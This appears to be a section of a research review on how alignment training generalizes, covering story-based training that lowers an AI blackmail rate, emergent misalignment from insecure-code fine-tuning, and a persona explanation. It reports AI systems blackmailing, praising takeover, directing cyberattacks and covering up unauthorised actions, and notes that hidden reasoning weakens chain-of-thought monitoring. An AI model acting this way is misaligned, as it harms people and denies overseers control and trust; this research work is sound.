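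A large collection of such documents, with an emphasis on stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table because they cover only blackmail and the models started from an earlier stage of training. In a smaller model, constitutional documents followed by good sample conversations improved every measure in a lighter version of the audit, and the advantage persisted through later reinforcement learning. That result doesn't show how much the stories would achieve alone.

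*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents describing different principles. The fine-tuning examples fit both sets of values, but the earlier documents gave each model an inductive bias toward one of them. This supports Byrnes's assumption that character training depends on what a model learned beforehand.

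Training a model to predict the text of stories changed what it did in situations the stories never described, which counts against the idea that a supervised learner only repeats its examples. The change was incomplete, however, and even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself.

Most of these experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and models of the smaller Haiku class, which are now old. Anthropic applied the methods to its commercial models from Opus 4.5 onwards, and reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The newer models' scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because descriptions of the test have been public since 2025 and may be in those models' training data. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 partly because they were pretrained before those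 descriptions were published.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the prompts had not asked for. Some of the model's answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming then praised dictators, recommended crimes or favoured taking over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

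According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance, so most answers were still normal. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't be the cause.

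#### The persona explanation

The best explanation so far is that the examples are evidence about the kind of character who would write them. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the assistant it is imitating means harm. A harmful assistant slips insecure code into an answer 90% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time, so each example multiplies the odds of harmful intent by 9. The probability rises to 42% after three examples and 98% after five. If the user asked for insecure code for a course, both assistants would supply it, so the probability would stay at 1 in 1,000. Networks need not calculate this explicitly, but gradient descent could have a similar effect if the network already represents characters and uses those representations for every subject.

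Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion weights. The model read each response twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was the same both times, the difference in the model's internal activity came only from the description of the speaker. The main differences lay along much the same few directions in four unrelated fields, including programming and sport. Their average overlap was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

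Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four fields also increased misalignment. This is what one would expect if the model treats the examples as evidence of character, because ignorance of one subject is a less likely explanation for recklessness in four.

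The 0% result is weaker evidence than the experiment that added the directions, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The fine-tuning may therefore have taught it very little. Wang and other researchers found "misaligned persona" features in a model's activity that predict and control the effect (described in *Follow the Gradient*, 2026).

Nadaf's own fine-tuning on code fits the explanation less well. The insecure code led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the educational version led to 4.5% to 8.0%, whereas Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers with the insecure code. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction in the first update of the weights.

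Larger models may be more prone to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Models learned to write the insecure code before they became misaligned elsewhere, so stopping the training early could avoid the problem. Du and colleagues' small model similarly learned addition before it memorised false answers, but in the misaligned models the later change affected unrelated questions.

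The persona explanation is still disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have tested the competing accounts on different models and data, so nobody can yet compare them fairly. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, whereas models trained on wrong advice mostly give harmful recommendations. A single "bad character" is therefore probably too simple an explanation.

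### Why some lessons stay narrow

Training on Anthropic's examples of resisting temptation carried over too little to new situations, while training on Betley and colleagues' insecure code carried over too much. The persona explanation may account for the difference. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone without saying why could be decent, afraid of getting caught, or just trained to decline in that sort of scenario. There are fewer innocent explanations for an assistant that slips security holes into a stranger's program. If the persona explanation is right, adding reasons to the good examples helps because it rules out some of the less admirable characters. This is only a plausible guess, since the experiments measured different things and used different, older models (Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which was released in 2024).

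More recently, Lindsey (2026), of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote in December's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but it takes account of much newer models than the experiments above. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

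Such failures may become harder to notice. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its chain of thought may show less of how it reached a decision. The team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly, during training and in use.
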